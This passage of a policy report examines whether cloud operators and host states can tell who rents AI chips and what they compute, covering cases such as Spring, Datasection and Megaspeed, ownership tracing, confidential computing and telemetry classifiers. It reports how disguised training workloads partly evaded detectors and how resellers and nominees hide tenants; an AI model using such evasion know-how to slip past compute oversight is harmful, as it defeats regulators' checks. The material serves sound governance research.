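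The parties that asked questions had money at stake or export rules that covered the chips, so they had reason to find out about the tenant and some means of doing so. Macquarie wanted to know about Spring because a breach of US export controls could have endangered its loan. Datasection's contracts allow it to withdraw if Washington changes the rules. Oracle dropped a reported $7 billion deal to rent about 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia to Tencent after pressure from the Trump administration, according to Hindustan Times. A host state with no rule of its own had neither the reason nor the means to find out, and American rules did not require anyone to inform it.

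As far as the reports show, the rentals were lawful. Nscale and Datasection did not have to smuggle anything or deceive a regulator, since the reports mention no Norwegian or Japanese regulator asking them anything. Even in the Dutch case, Microsoft acted on its own terms of service, and Karremans did not claim that anyone had broken Dutch law. Because the states were simply not told about the tenants, these cases cannot show how well a reporting duty would work against a tenant determined to evade it. The allegations about Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose ties to China have been investigated by American officials, are closer to deliberate evasion.

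Exposure was also slow. Datasection's chips arrived in August 2025, and the press named Tencent in December. Spring was paying Nscale in 2025, and its name became public in September 2026. A 90-day training run could have started and finished in either interval.

These three cases are a poor guide to how common undisclosed tenants are, because they include only tenants that somebody exposed. Employees and officials talked to The Guardian. Nscale had to disclose information because it wanted to sell shares in New York. Datasection is a listed company whose share price had nearly tripled during 2025, and it attracted a short seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls) who was soon asking about Tencent. Reporters would have much less information about a privately funded operator with discreet staff and a tenant that pays in advance. Host states cannot currently tell whether there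 are many such arrangements or hardly any.

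## Does the operator know who its customer is?

Nscale knew that ByteDance owned Spring because it had hired a third party to check. Few cloud customers undergo such a check. How much an operator learns about a customer depends mostly on how much the customer spends, and the operator often identifies only the company that signed the contract.

### Opening an account

Anyone with a payment card can open an account with a large cloud company in a few minutes. The customer enters a name, an address, an email address and a phone number. The operator typically sends a code to the phone and makes a small test charge to the card. A business in the EU also enters its VAT number, which affects who accounts for the tax. The operator can look up this number in an EU database. It also compares the customer's name with sanctions lists, such as the US Treasury's list of people and firms that Americans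 may not do business with.

These checks mainly protect the operator from fraud, unpaid bills and fines, and none concerns ownership. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, noted that US cloud companies were not then required to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. A later section covers the rules governments have tried since.

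But a payment card alone will not get anyone a large cluster. Cloud companies often set a new account's quota for their most powerful chips at zero, so the customer has to ask for more. Someone who needs thousands of chips must usually reserve them well in advance, and Egan and Heim note that customers spending tens of millions of dollars normally negotiate with a sales team. The two sides must agree on the network, the delivery date and the price, and the contract may run for years. Egan and Heim add that the operator may already do something like an identity check at this stage, to make sure it gets paid.

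An operator in such a negotiation will normally know its customer well, including who the customer's directors are and who may sign for it. If the operator is borrowing to buy the chips, its lenders will ask questions too, as Macquarie did about Spring. But a credit check assesses the customer's ability to pay, so a customer that pays a year in advance is an excellent credit risk regardless of who supplied the money.

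### Where the operator's knowledge stops

The company that signs the contract may not be the one that uses the chips. A reseller has a commercial reason to keep its customer list from the operator, which could otherwise approach those customers directly. The operator then has one large account, and only the reseller knows how many firms are using it.

Subsidiaries with unfamiliar names, such as Spring, are a smaller obstacle to the operator. A new subsidiary has no credit history, so the operator will want to know who guarantees its payments. A host official who reads only the name on the contract doesn't get that information.

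It is harder to identify who controls a company that uses nominees. A nominee holds shares or a directorship on someone else's behalf, which is legal in many countries. Singapore, for example, requires every company to have at least one director who lives there, so foreign founders often hire one. The company register then correctly names the director, but that person may be following someone else's instructions.

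Some customers also train models for other organisations. Suppose an engineering firm in Dublin rents 2,000 chips, trains a model for a foreign defence ministry and hands over the finished files. The firm is a real business with known owners. The operator could check every owner without learning of the ministry, because the ministry owns no part of the firm.

### Tracing the owner

To find a customer's beneficial owner, the operator looks up the customer's shareholders in the company register. If one of them is another company, the operator looks up that company's shareholders, and continues until it reaches a person, a state or a listed company with no dominant shareholder. Anti-money-laundering rules commonly set the threshold at 25% of the shares. Egan and Heim use a US Treasury definition, under which a beneficial owner either owns at least 25% of a company or exercises substantial control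 over it.

The percentage part of such a test can miss people who control a tenant, even when every register entry is correct. If a woman owns 60% of a holding company that owns 40% of a cloud tenant, multiplying the two gives her 24% of the tenant, just under the threshold. But her majority lets her decide how the holding company votes, and a 40% block is often enough to choose the board if small investors hold the rest. Five partners with 20% each would also fall below the threshold, even if they always voted together.

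A US rule, suspended until 10 January 2027, calculates ownership differently. The Entity List names organisations that companies may not supply with controlled American goods without a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the US export-control agency, the rule would extend those restrictions to any firm that listed organisations own by at least 50%, separately or together. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that stakes of 30% and 20% would add up, and that coverage would pass down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owned half of a firm that owned half of a tenant, the rule would therefore cover the tenant, although the listed company's share of it would be only 25%. A listed company with a 49% stake and the right to appoint the board would not trigger the rule, because it is based on ownership rather than control. The rule also excludes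 companies formed in the United States.

States can acquire influence with much smaller stakes. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed investor took 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing and received one of its three board seats. ByteDance says the stake does not affect its business outside China, but an outsider could not test that claim from the share register alone.

Contracts can also replace shares. Alibaba Group Holding, the Cayman Islands company at the top of the Chinese technology group, has contractual rights to the profits of Alibaba's business in China, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026). A test that includes "substantial control" can cover such arrangements, but the evidence is in private agreements. An operator has to ask the customer for them and may not receive them all.

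### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips in Southeast Asia, has been both a customer and an operator. It bought chips from Nvidia, reserved space in a Malaysian data centre and rented computing power to its own customers. Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in The Straits Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China in breach of export controls.

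Megaspeed's ownership changed twice in 2023. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* traces the company to 7Road, a Chinese games and cloud-computing firm with state investors. In March it took the name Megaspeed, and Huang Le Limited became its owner. In November ownership passed to Swiftdata, a Singapore company only weeks old, so a supplier that checked the owner in spring would have had the wrong name by winter. Swiftdata holds all of Megaspeed's shares, and the same man is the sole director of both companies. When The Straits Times visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, it found an interior design firm whose co-founder said he had been there for more than four years and did not know Swiftdata.

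The list of directors was also a poor guide to who ran the business. Alice Huang (Huang Le) stopped being Megaspeed's managing director in November 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Yet American agents interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, and Singapore's government has since described her as a former key controller of the company, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that she had committed an offence over server purchases, but warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026).

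Alibaba has a claim on some of the Megaspeed group's equipment, though it is not a shareholder of Megaspeed. In June 2024 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged computer and network equipment to Apex, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. Apex could claim the equipment if Speedmatrix did not meet certain obligations, and The Business Times found that the pledge was still active in November 2026. According to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), the Financial Times described the pledge as security for a loan from Apex.

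A secured loan does not by itself amount to control. Macquarie also lent money for chips, and nobody suggests that it controls Nscale. But Alibaba was reportedly a major customer of Megaspeed too. A company that both finances and rents the chips may have more say over their use than the shareholder, yet a test based on percentage ownership would count its stake as zero.

Nvidia apparently knew that Megaspeed was serving Alibaba, because Megaspeed named Alibaba as its anchor customer before joining Nvidia's cloud partner programme in November 2023, according to a Wall Street Journal account in ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026). The Journal's sources say that renting computing power in Malaysia to Alibaba was legal. The serious allegation is that some servers later went to a company in Shanghai, which would have broken US export rules.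 According to Tom's Hardware's *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China*, Bloomberg reported in late November that export-controlled Nvidia chips were running in a Shanghai data centre that Megaspeed had shown to investors in 2024 as its largest. Whether Megaspeed helped bring the chips there is unconfirmed.

Megaspeed says that it runs a lawful business and complies with US export controls. According to ServerNews, it has also denied renting computing power to Chinese entities and says that Nvidia and the US and Malaysian authorities have inspected it repeatedly. Its denial is hard to reconcile with the reports about Alibaba, unless Megaspeed was using "Chinese entities" more narrowly than the newspapers did.

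The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and Apex on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Alibaba calls Apex's listing a mistake and says Apex has never diverted restricted chips. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, but the authorities had disclosed no charges against it by mid-November, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. Singapore's police are still investigating Megaspeed and six people.

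Bridge Data Centres, Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia, acted sooner. In February 2026 it told its lenders that another company, Zenlayer, would take over the 68.4 MW it had reserved for Megaspeed. That capacity could run roughly 50,000 H100 chips. ServerNews, citing Bloomberg, reports that Bridge ended its relationship with Megaspeed after the US began looking into Megaspeed's ownership. The customer could have changed without any change to the site's grid-connection file.

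Governments were also slow to share what they knew. The United States opened its inquiry in 2024, and Singapore opened its own in February 2025. Singapore's home affairs ministry says it learned of the American interest only on 24 June 2025, when US officials came to inspect the company.

### Two buyers in California

The buyers in CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (November 2026) are easier to trace. RiCloud AI, a data centre company in San Jose, belongs to Yuxing InfoTech, which is based in Shenzhen and listed in Hong Kong. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner about ten weeks after it was incorporated and now has priority access to advanced chips. Nvidia did not answer questions about what checks it had made first. The US government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of any wrongdoing.

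CBS News found the parent company in corporate filings, so Nvidia could have found it too. Working out what the ownership means is harder. Yuxing's chief executive has a degree from a Chinese military university, for example, but that is weak evidence that the army influences how RiCloud uses its chips.

RiCloud's own customer better illustrates the limits of an operator's knowledge. In 2026 RiCloud agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia B300 chips to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company known mainly for importing whisky. The price, $120 million, is nearly 200 times Agencia's net income for 2025. At eight chips per server, the deal covers 2,400 chips, slightly more than Spring had at Glomfjord. RiCloud knows that Agencia is its customer. But Agencia announced in February that it was moving into data centres, so it may rent the machines on to others, and RiCloud would not necessarily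 learn from its contract who they were.

The second company, Aivres, builds servers around Nvidia chips. It is the American subsidiary of a Chinese company, Inspur, and changed its name from Inspur after the United States blacklisted companies in the Inspur group in March 2023. Aivres is not on the blacklist, and Nvidia still places it in its highest tier of partners. Because Aivres is an American company, the suspended 50% rule would not cover it either.

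Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia from April 2024 to February 2026, according to a New York Times count cited by CBS News. Its Nvidia servers went to Megaspeed and another company in Malaysia, Aolani, which provided cloud services to Alibaba and ByteDance. A Malaysian customs officer might have seen an American sender and a local importer on the paperwork, even though the sender had a Chinese parent and the importer had Chinese customers.

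Nvidia's accounts show that the country a sale is assigned to depends on which fact the seller records about the customer. The company used to sort its sales by the customer's billing address. In November 2025 it switched to the location of the customer's headquarters, and the change showed that another $7.9 billion of its 2024 sales had gone to firms based in China. The new method still counts sales to RiCloud as American because it uses the headquarters of the customer, not of the customer's parent company.

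### Are there still only a few large customers?

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require operators to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, like those banks do, on anyone renting enough computing power to train a leading AI model. The operator would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and owners, and a general statement of what the computing was for. Where relevant, it would also look into any companies the customer was subletting to.

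Under one proposal, cloud operators would check the identity of customers whose computing use passed a threshold, which was considered feasible because there would be so few of them. The suggested starting point was about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at an estimated cost of around $50 million. Only a handful of models had reached that level. Most customers would probably fall far below the threshold or well above it, and operators could set alerts at 50% and 80% of it to catch the few borderline cases. There were also few suppliers, and companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon could afford compliance staff. Customers would already have the ownership documents, because their banks require them.

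RiCloud's lease and the Datasection and Spring contracts were each large enough for the companies to negotiate, and in each case the operator knew its direct customer. A rule requiring operators to record that customer's name would be a small burden.

The number of suppliers has grown, though. Nanos and colleagues tracked 209 AI cloud providers for their 2025 comparison and rated 84, which they said covered about 95% of the market by volume. A regulator could supervise 84 companies, and financial regulators supervise many more. But some of the newcomers have little experience of checking customers. Datasection came from marketing, and RiCloud was founded in autumn 2025.

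Faster chips have also made it easier for customers to reach any fixed compute threshold. By a common estimate, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. On the assumptions used earlier, Spring's 2,304 chips could do that much computing in under four months. A fixed threshold would therefore cover more customers every year. Egan and Heim foresaw this and wanted the government to review the threshold regularly. Raising it would keep the number of customers small, but would exclude tenants the size of Spring, which a host state may well want to know about.

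Resellers are the biggest problem for the argument. Egan and Heim considered a different case, in which a developer splits a project among several operators to stay under the threshold. They suggested that operators compare customer records, perhaps with cryptographic methods that reveal only the matches, although US competition law might be an obstacle. They also observed that developers prefer one large, tightly connected cluster, which makes splitting unattractive. That preference doesn't protect against resale, because a cluster can be resold several times without being split. The operator could identify the user only if each company in the chain checked its own customer and passed on what it found.

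The other weakness they acknowledged was shell companies. They hoped that a US rule due to take effect in January 2024, which required companies to report their owners to the Treasury, would help. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so RiCloud did not have to report its owners when it was set up that autumn.

They added that, with so few large customers, a government team could investigate some of these customers itself. Such investigations can be slow. American and Singaporean investigators looking into Megaspeed have had sales records, an on-site inspection and an interview with the chief executive to draw on, but both inquiries were still open in November 2026.

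## Can the operator tell what a customer is computing?

RiCloud can learn a good deal about Agencia's directors and finances without learning what its 2,400 chips will compute. To link an account to its workload, an operator needs evidence about the machines and the programs on them, which comes in three kinds. Billing and allocation records show which chips the account had, where they were and how long it had them. Telemetry is routine hardware measurements, such as power draw, utilisation and network traffic. The tenant's data and code would establish what the workload is, but operators normally do not read them.

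| Information | Examples | Does the operator have it by default? | What can put it out of reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and allocation records | Chips, hours, data centre, services ordered | Yes | Nothing, for the operator's direct customers |
| Telemetry from the cluster | Power draw of each server, traffic between servers | Yes | Very little, since the operator usually runs the meters and the network |
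| Telemetry from the chip | Utilisation, memory use, temperature | At some operators | Bare-metal rental or confidential computing |
| Data and code | Training data, the model, users' questions | Not on rented machines | Contracts, encryption or confidential computing |

The table divides telemetry into two groups because some operators monitor their chips more closely than others. Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small operators and interviewed people at both kinds between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that operators already measure power and network traffic to keep their clusters running properly. Some also record how heavily each chip and its memory are used.

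Billing records can reveal something about the workload when a customer orders a finished service. A translation service, for example, charges by the amount of text translated, so the bill shows that the customer was translating. If the customer rents chips instead, the hourly price is the same whatever it runs on them, so the bill doesn't show what it ran.

### Why the operator does not simply look

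On most rented machines, the main barrier to the operator reading the tenant's data is a contract. Heim and colleagues report that operators look at customer data only with permission, to keep a cluster running, or when the law compels them. Microsoft, for example, cited its privacy commitments to explain why it had not opened the Israeli ministry's files. Such promises leave the data readable, so a government with the necessary legal power could still require the operator to look.

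Microsoft offers Azure customers encryption for stored data and data moving across a network, along with limits on which Microsoft staff can get access (Microsoft, 2022). But an ordinary server has to decrypt data before it can work on them, so while a job runs, the data sit unencrypted in memory, where someone with full control of the server could read them.

Confidential computing protects the data during this stage as well. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how it works on Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, and on the newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200:

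1. The operator switches the AI chip to confidential mode and restarts it. The server also needs a general-purpose processor from Intel or AMD that can isolate a virtual machine from the operator.
2. The chip starts up and loads only firmware (its built-in software) that Nvidia has signed.
3. The operator creates a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the hypervisor cannot read. Software inside this machine and the firmware on the AI chip agree on a secret key.
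4. The chip produces a signed report on its identity and firmware, and a verification service compares the report with the values it expects. Engineers call this step attestation.
5. If the report passes, the tenant's programs can run. Data travel between the processor and the AI chip in encrypted form, and the chip decrypts them in its own protected memory.
6. After the job, the system clears the chip before it shuts down the virtual machine, and destroys the keys.

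The signature in the fourth step depends on a private key that Nvidia builds into each chip at the factory and never exposes to software, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. A tenant can therefore withhold the key that unlocks its model until the hardware passes the check. If the protection works as designed, the operator could not read the model even under a court order, because it does not hold the tenant's key.

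### What stays visible

Confidential computing does not hide billing and allocation records from the operator. The operator still has to assign the chips, so it knows which account has them, for how long, and where they are. It can also cut off the power or the network, which Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude from the threats the system is meant to prevent. So an operator could end a customer's job without being able to see what the job was.

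Full confidential mode restricts telemetry from inside the chip more heavily. Nvidia disables the performance counters, which record details such as how many instructions a chip has carried out, because someone could use them to infer what the program does. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that technicians who manage the server remotely get only an "anonymous card health-only level of detail", but do not specify whether this includes power draw.

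The operator can measure power outside the chip, at the server's power supply or in the rack. It can also measure how much data passes between servers, even when it cannot read that data. These measurements should remain available in confidential mode because they do not rely on data reported by the chip.

The technology has so far suited inference better than large training runs. In August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) supported only one Blackwell chip per confidential virtual machine. Eight Hopper chips in one server could work together in a separate protected mode, but the links between them were unencrypted. Neither mode worked with GPUDirect RDMA, a feature that lets a chip exchange data with another server without first copying the data into its own server's main memory. Training on thousands of chips involves constant exchanges between servers and would probably be much slower without this feature.

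The limits are easing. According to NVIDIA's newer account, confidential mode can cover up to eight Blackwell chips, with encrypted links between them. In the company's test of a 397-billion-parameter model on the B300, a recent Blackwell chip, confidential mode reduced throughput by 1% to 7.5%. The test covered inference only. NVIDIA's next system, Vera Rubin, encrypts the connections among all 72 AI chips and 36 general-purpose processors in a rack, according to VentureBeat. A cluster of several thousand chips would fill dozens of these racks, and the traffic between racks would need protection too.

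Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Azure, CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale among the clouds adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, but not how many of their customers use it. Inference may be the more common use for now, since the speed penalty is small and a company that serves a valuable model from another company's data center has an obvious reason to hide the model from the operator.

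### How training differs from inference

Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that an operator may be able to work out the type and size of a workload without reading any data or code. They also argued that operators already held most of the information they would need.

Training repeats three steps. The model makes predictions from a batch of data (the forward pass). The chips then calculate how each parameter contributed to the errors (the backward pass) and adjust the parameters (the optimizer update). Inference needs only the forward pass. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token and the backward pass takes about four, which is why the rule given earlier for estimating training compute has a factor of six.

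In a large training run, thousands of chips go through this cycle together. They run at a fairly constant load for weeks and exchange data in a regular pattern, while little traffic enters or leaves the cluster. When chips serve a chatbot, their load varies with user demand, which usually falls at night, and requests and answers move in and out of the cluster all the time.

The size of the cluster is a strong clue to what a customer is computing. Heim and colleagues point out that a customer who asks for tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast internal network is much more likely than others to be training a large model. They suggest starting with such customers, which lets the operator ignore nearly everyone else. The operator would ask these customers to declare what they were running and compare their declarations with the telemetry. A later section covers whether an independent party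 could check the result.

Telemetry can also improve estimates of how much computation a customer has done. On the assumptions used earlier, an account with 32,500 H100 chips for 90 days could have performed up to 10^26 FLOP. If telemetry showed that the chips were idle for 30 of those days, the limit would fall to about 6.7 × 10^25. However, the standard utilisation figure for Nvidia chips is the share of time a chip spends running any program at all, so a chip can show 100% while performing 40% of the operations it is capable of. Heim and colleagues note that power use does not rise in proportion to the work done, so it is an imperfect substitute.

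In 2024, there was little evidence that operators could classify customers' workloads. Heim and colleagues cited a study of more than 3,000 computing jobs from the MIT Supercloud dataset. Its classifiers were 95% accurate at telling ten kinds of AI model apart, which is a different task from separating training from inference. Heim and colleagues also warned that researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on a narrow range of hardware. They added that even a 5% error rate might be too high if an operator had to report flagged customers to a regulator.

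### A test with the chip's own readings

Two studies from 2026 directly test whether training can be distinguished from inference. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 others (16 according to a table in the paper), including scientific simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They used nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop card to the B200, with at most eight chips at a time.

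The researchers recorded nine standard readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and utilisation. Collecting these does not noticeably slow the job or expose its data and code. More detailed profiling can make a job 13 to 54 times slower, according to figures they cite for another study, so an operator could hardly leave it on all the time.

The researchers then trained a classifier to tell from 30 seconds of readings whether a chip was training a model. It was right 98.2% of the time. It identified 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. The test runs were not in the classifier's training data, but other runs of the same workload usually were. When the researchers excluded an entire workload from the training data and tested on it, average accuracy was 97.6% for ordinary jobs. The classifier also worked well on chip models that were not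 in its training data, provided that the data covered a range of others.

Rahman and Tajdari tried to disguise 59 of the 93 training workloads as something else. The classifier averaged 95.2% accuracy on kinds of disguise that were new to it. The average fell to 92.2% when they included disguises designed with knowledge of how the classifier worked, and accuracy was only 43% on the hardest kind.

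The paper argues that energy use reveals training, because training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. But an operator does not know how many tokens a tenant has processed. A chip that runs inference all day may use as much energy as one that trains for eight hours and then stops. Changes in the readings over time are therefore more useful than the total. Rahman and Tajdari found a similar problem with the ratio of arithmetic to data moved to and from memory. In 101 of 286 set-ups without training, this ratio fell within the range typical of training.

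### What a 3% error rate means

Most customers of a large cloud are not training big models, so even a false-positive rate of 3.06% can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose an operator checks 1,000 customers, of whom 10 are training. At the rates in the study, it would flag all or nearly all of the 10 and about 30 of the others, so about three in four flagged customers would not be training.

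Repeated checks help only if the errors are random. A day has 2,880 periods of 30 seconds, so a chip that never trains would be wrongly flagged as training about 88 times a day. If those errors were random, the operator could ignore occasional flags and look for chips that appeared to be training for hours. But an unusual inference job may look like training every time, and more checks would not correct the error.

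Operators can adjust the classifier to flag fewer workloads, but it will then miss more training. They can also check only the customers with enough chips for a large run. Training is much more common in that group, so a larger share of the flags would be correct.

The operator may also have trouble getting the readings. When an operator assigns an AI chip to a tenant's virtual machine, the Nvidia software inside that machine has exclusive use of the chip, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. The operator then has to use the server's separate management system or rely on the tenant to run a monitoring program. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the tenant does not control the server's operating system or the hypervisor, which is not true on bare metal.

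### A test with a power probe

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and measured changes in the current ten million times a second. This method does not rely on the chip's software.

The researchers made 930 five-second recordings. Of these, 680 were of 17 openly available language models with between 4 billion and 21 billion parameters. The researchers recorded each model ten times doing inference and ten times doing each of three forms of training. The other 250 recordings were of 25 workloads unrelated to AI, including an idle chip.

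The classifier sorted recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not seen before. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.955 with the three groups weighted equally. Training made up more than half the recordings, so the lower score suggests the classifier did somewhat worse on at least one of the smaller groups.

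Training stood out mainly because of the optimizer update, when the chip spends more time moving data and less on arithmetic, which briefly changes its power draw. Gargiulo and Kulp arranged their tests so that every training recording contained at least one complete update. An operator could not count on that with a very large model. On the assumptions used earlier, 16,000 H100s would need about six seconds for one cycle of a 400-billion-parameter model with 16 million tokens per batch. A five-second recording would sometimes miss the update, so the operator would need longer recordings.

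The researchers also made 680 recordings of training under four kinds of disguise. They tested the classifier on each kind after it had learned from the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, and between 48% and 88% under the hardest. Adding a rule written with the hardest disguise in mind raised the detection rate for that disguise to at least 98%. All four disguises slowed training, by 28% to 69%.

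Gargiulo and Kulp cite 98.2% as the average accuracy for unfamiliar disguises in Rahman and Tajdari's earlier study. That study reports 98.2% as its overall accuracy, and its figures for unfamiliar disguises are the lower ones given above.

An external probe should also work in confidential mode, because it measures the current before it reaches the chip, but neither study tested this. The probe could be slower than the one in the study, because accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers kept one reading in 256. That is still about 39,000 readings a second, far more than an electricity meter takes. Somebody would also have to fit and maintain a probe for every chip, or at least for a sample of chips. An operator could do this on its own premises, but a host state would need access to them.

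### Thousands of chips

A host state would be most interested in clusters thousands of times larger than the equipment in these tests. Neither study used more than one server, and the largest model Rahman and Tajdari trained had 70 billion parameters.

Large runs should be easier to recognise, because their chips have to exchange data at every cycle and the operator can measure this traffic on its own network. In the telemetry study, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips, which was better than its average for single chips. Rahman and Tajdari expect this advantage to carry over to many servers, but they have not tested it.

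The study also left out some jobs that real data centres run, such as inference for many users at once, as in a popular chatbot, and large-scale processing of data before training. A service with steady worldwide demand could keep its chips as busy at night as during the day. The study used only Nvidia chips, so an operator with Google or Amazon chips would have to collect its own data and train a new classifier.

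Errors in classifying individual chips matter less in a large cluster if the operator also uses network data. In a cluster of 32,000 chips doing only inference, with a 3.06% error rate, about 980 chips would look like they were training at any moment. But these chips would be scattered among different jobs. If they were not exchanging data with one another at regular intervals, the operator could conclude that they were not part of one large training run.

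The same method would help with mixed workloads. Allocation records do not show how a tenant divides its cluster among jobs, but traffic patterns could reveal that, say, two-thirds of the servers were running one job and the rest small experiments. The operator would then have a tighter upper limit on the size of the largest run. It would still have to watch for changes, because the tenant can reassign servers at any time without notice.

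### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference that both studies tested. A model produces answers to a set of tasks, a program or another model scores them, and the chips adjust the first model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle then repeats, so the inference that produces the answers is part of training.

When a model trains on answers it has generated, generating them can take up most of the time. If the model trains once on every answer, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations by the usual rule. But a language model generates its answers one token at a time, which often uses the chip poorly. If utilisation were 5% during generation and 40% during training, the chips would spend about 73% of their time on what looked like inference.

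Developers can also divide the work, with some chips producing answers and others updating the model. A classifier that looked at one chip at a time might label every chip correctly but miss that both groups belong to the same training run. The clearest sign might be the network traffic, because the second group has to keep sending updated parameters to the first. None of the studies discussed here tests whether an operator could reliably recognise this pattern.

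The problem has grown since 2024. Heim and colleagues treated reinforcement learning as one way to refine a finished model with a smaller set of data, and considered the initial training the most practical stage to monitor. Developers have since put much more computing power into reinforcement learning. A law that limits training compute should therefore state whether it counts the compute a model uses to produce answers for its own training. In the example above, leaving this out would reduce the total by a quarter.

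### Purpose and ownership

Even a perfect classifier would identify only the type of computation. One of Rahman and Tajdari's inference workloads was Whisper, a speech-to-text model. The chip's readings would be much the same whether the recordings were university lectures or intercepted phone calls. The same limitation applies to training, since a customer service model and an intelligence agency's model can have the same design and train on the same number of chips.

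Telemetry also doesn't show who owns a customer. The same job on Spring's 2,304 chips would have drawn the same power if Spring had belonged to a Norwegian bank instead of ByteDance.

Confidential computing might eventually let a tenant prove that it used a particular set of training data, or that its model passed a particular safety test, without revealing the data or the model. Heim and colleagues describe such a system, but when they wrote, nobody had fully tested one in commercial use. It would also require the tenant's cooperation, and proof of which data went into a model would not show what the tenant intended to do with that model.

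## Which customer-checking rules have governments tried?

Operators check their customers mainly to protect themselves from fraud and unpaid bills. Several governments have tried to make these checks a legal duty, and the United States has gone furthest. As the home state of the largest operators and of Nvidia, it can make rules that apply to data centres in other countries. It can also decide who receives the information the checks collect.

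### The American proposal of 2024

On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to run customer identification programmes, which are written procedures for establishing who their foreign customers are. Companies would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number and payment details, and the internet addresses used to log in. They would also have had to identify beneficial owners, using the test of 25% ownership or substantial control described earlier. They could have chosen their own verification methods, but would have had to certify to the department every year that they had a programme.

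The proposal extended these duties to resale. An American operator could supply a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran its own identification programme. The operator had to give the department a copy of that programme within ten days of a request, and to drop any reseller that did not comply.

Under a separate duty, operators would have had 15 days to report any transaction with a foreign customer that could result in the training of a large AI model with the potential to help in cyberattacks. The department was to define such models in detail, and the 2023 executive order set a default threshold of 10^26 operations on a very large cluster. The report would have included the customer's name, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, and the type of chip. A foreign reseller would have sent the same information to its American supplier, which would have passed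 it on.

One filing would therefore have covered all three links in attribution, but it would have gone to the US Commerce Department. If a Singaporean company had trained a large model on an American operator's chips in Ireland, the Irish government would not have received the report. The rule also applied only to American companies and their resellers. Nscale, a British company, would have had to check customers only when it resold American capacity.

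The legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. President Obama declared one over foreign cyberattacks in 2015. In January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write identification rules for cloud companies. President Biden's order of October 2023 added the duties on resellers and AI training.

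Cloud companies and their trade associations had objected since the department first asked for comments on the idea in 2021. They expected foreign customers to move to providers outside the United States that asked fewer questions, and argued that determined attackers would sign up with stolen identities anyway. The AI duty was also hard to apply, because operators would have had to judge which transactions "could result" in a large training run without knowing what their customers compute. The duty might have covered any customer that rented enough chips, even one that only ran a chatbot.

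The privacy objections concerned the amount of personal data companies would have had to collect. To find its foreign customers, a company would have had to ask all its customers, including Americans, who they were, and then store their payment and login details for years. European customers posed a further problem because EU data protection law restricts the transfer of personal data to foreign authorities.

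The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and the department does not appear to have issued a final rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term, which removed the presidential instruction behind the AI reports and the reseller duties. The revocation did not affect Trump's own 2021 order, so the department could still return to the identification programmes.

### Export rules before November 2026

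Meanwhile, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was targeting the same tenants through export controls on the chips. Since November 2023, companies have needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the firm itself is elsewhere, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary needed a licence to buy the chips but could apparently still rent them.

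In autumn 2024, BIS opened an approval scheme under which approved foreign data centres could receive American chips more quickly. In return, a data centre's operator might have to give BIS detailed information about its customers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024). The host state also had to give the US government assurances about the technology, and could do so without having the customer information that BIS held.

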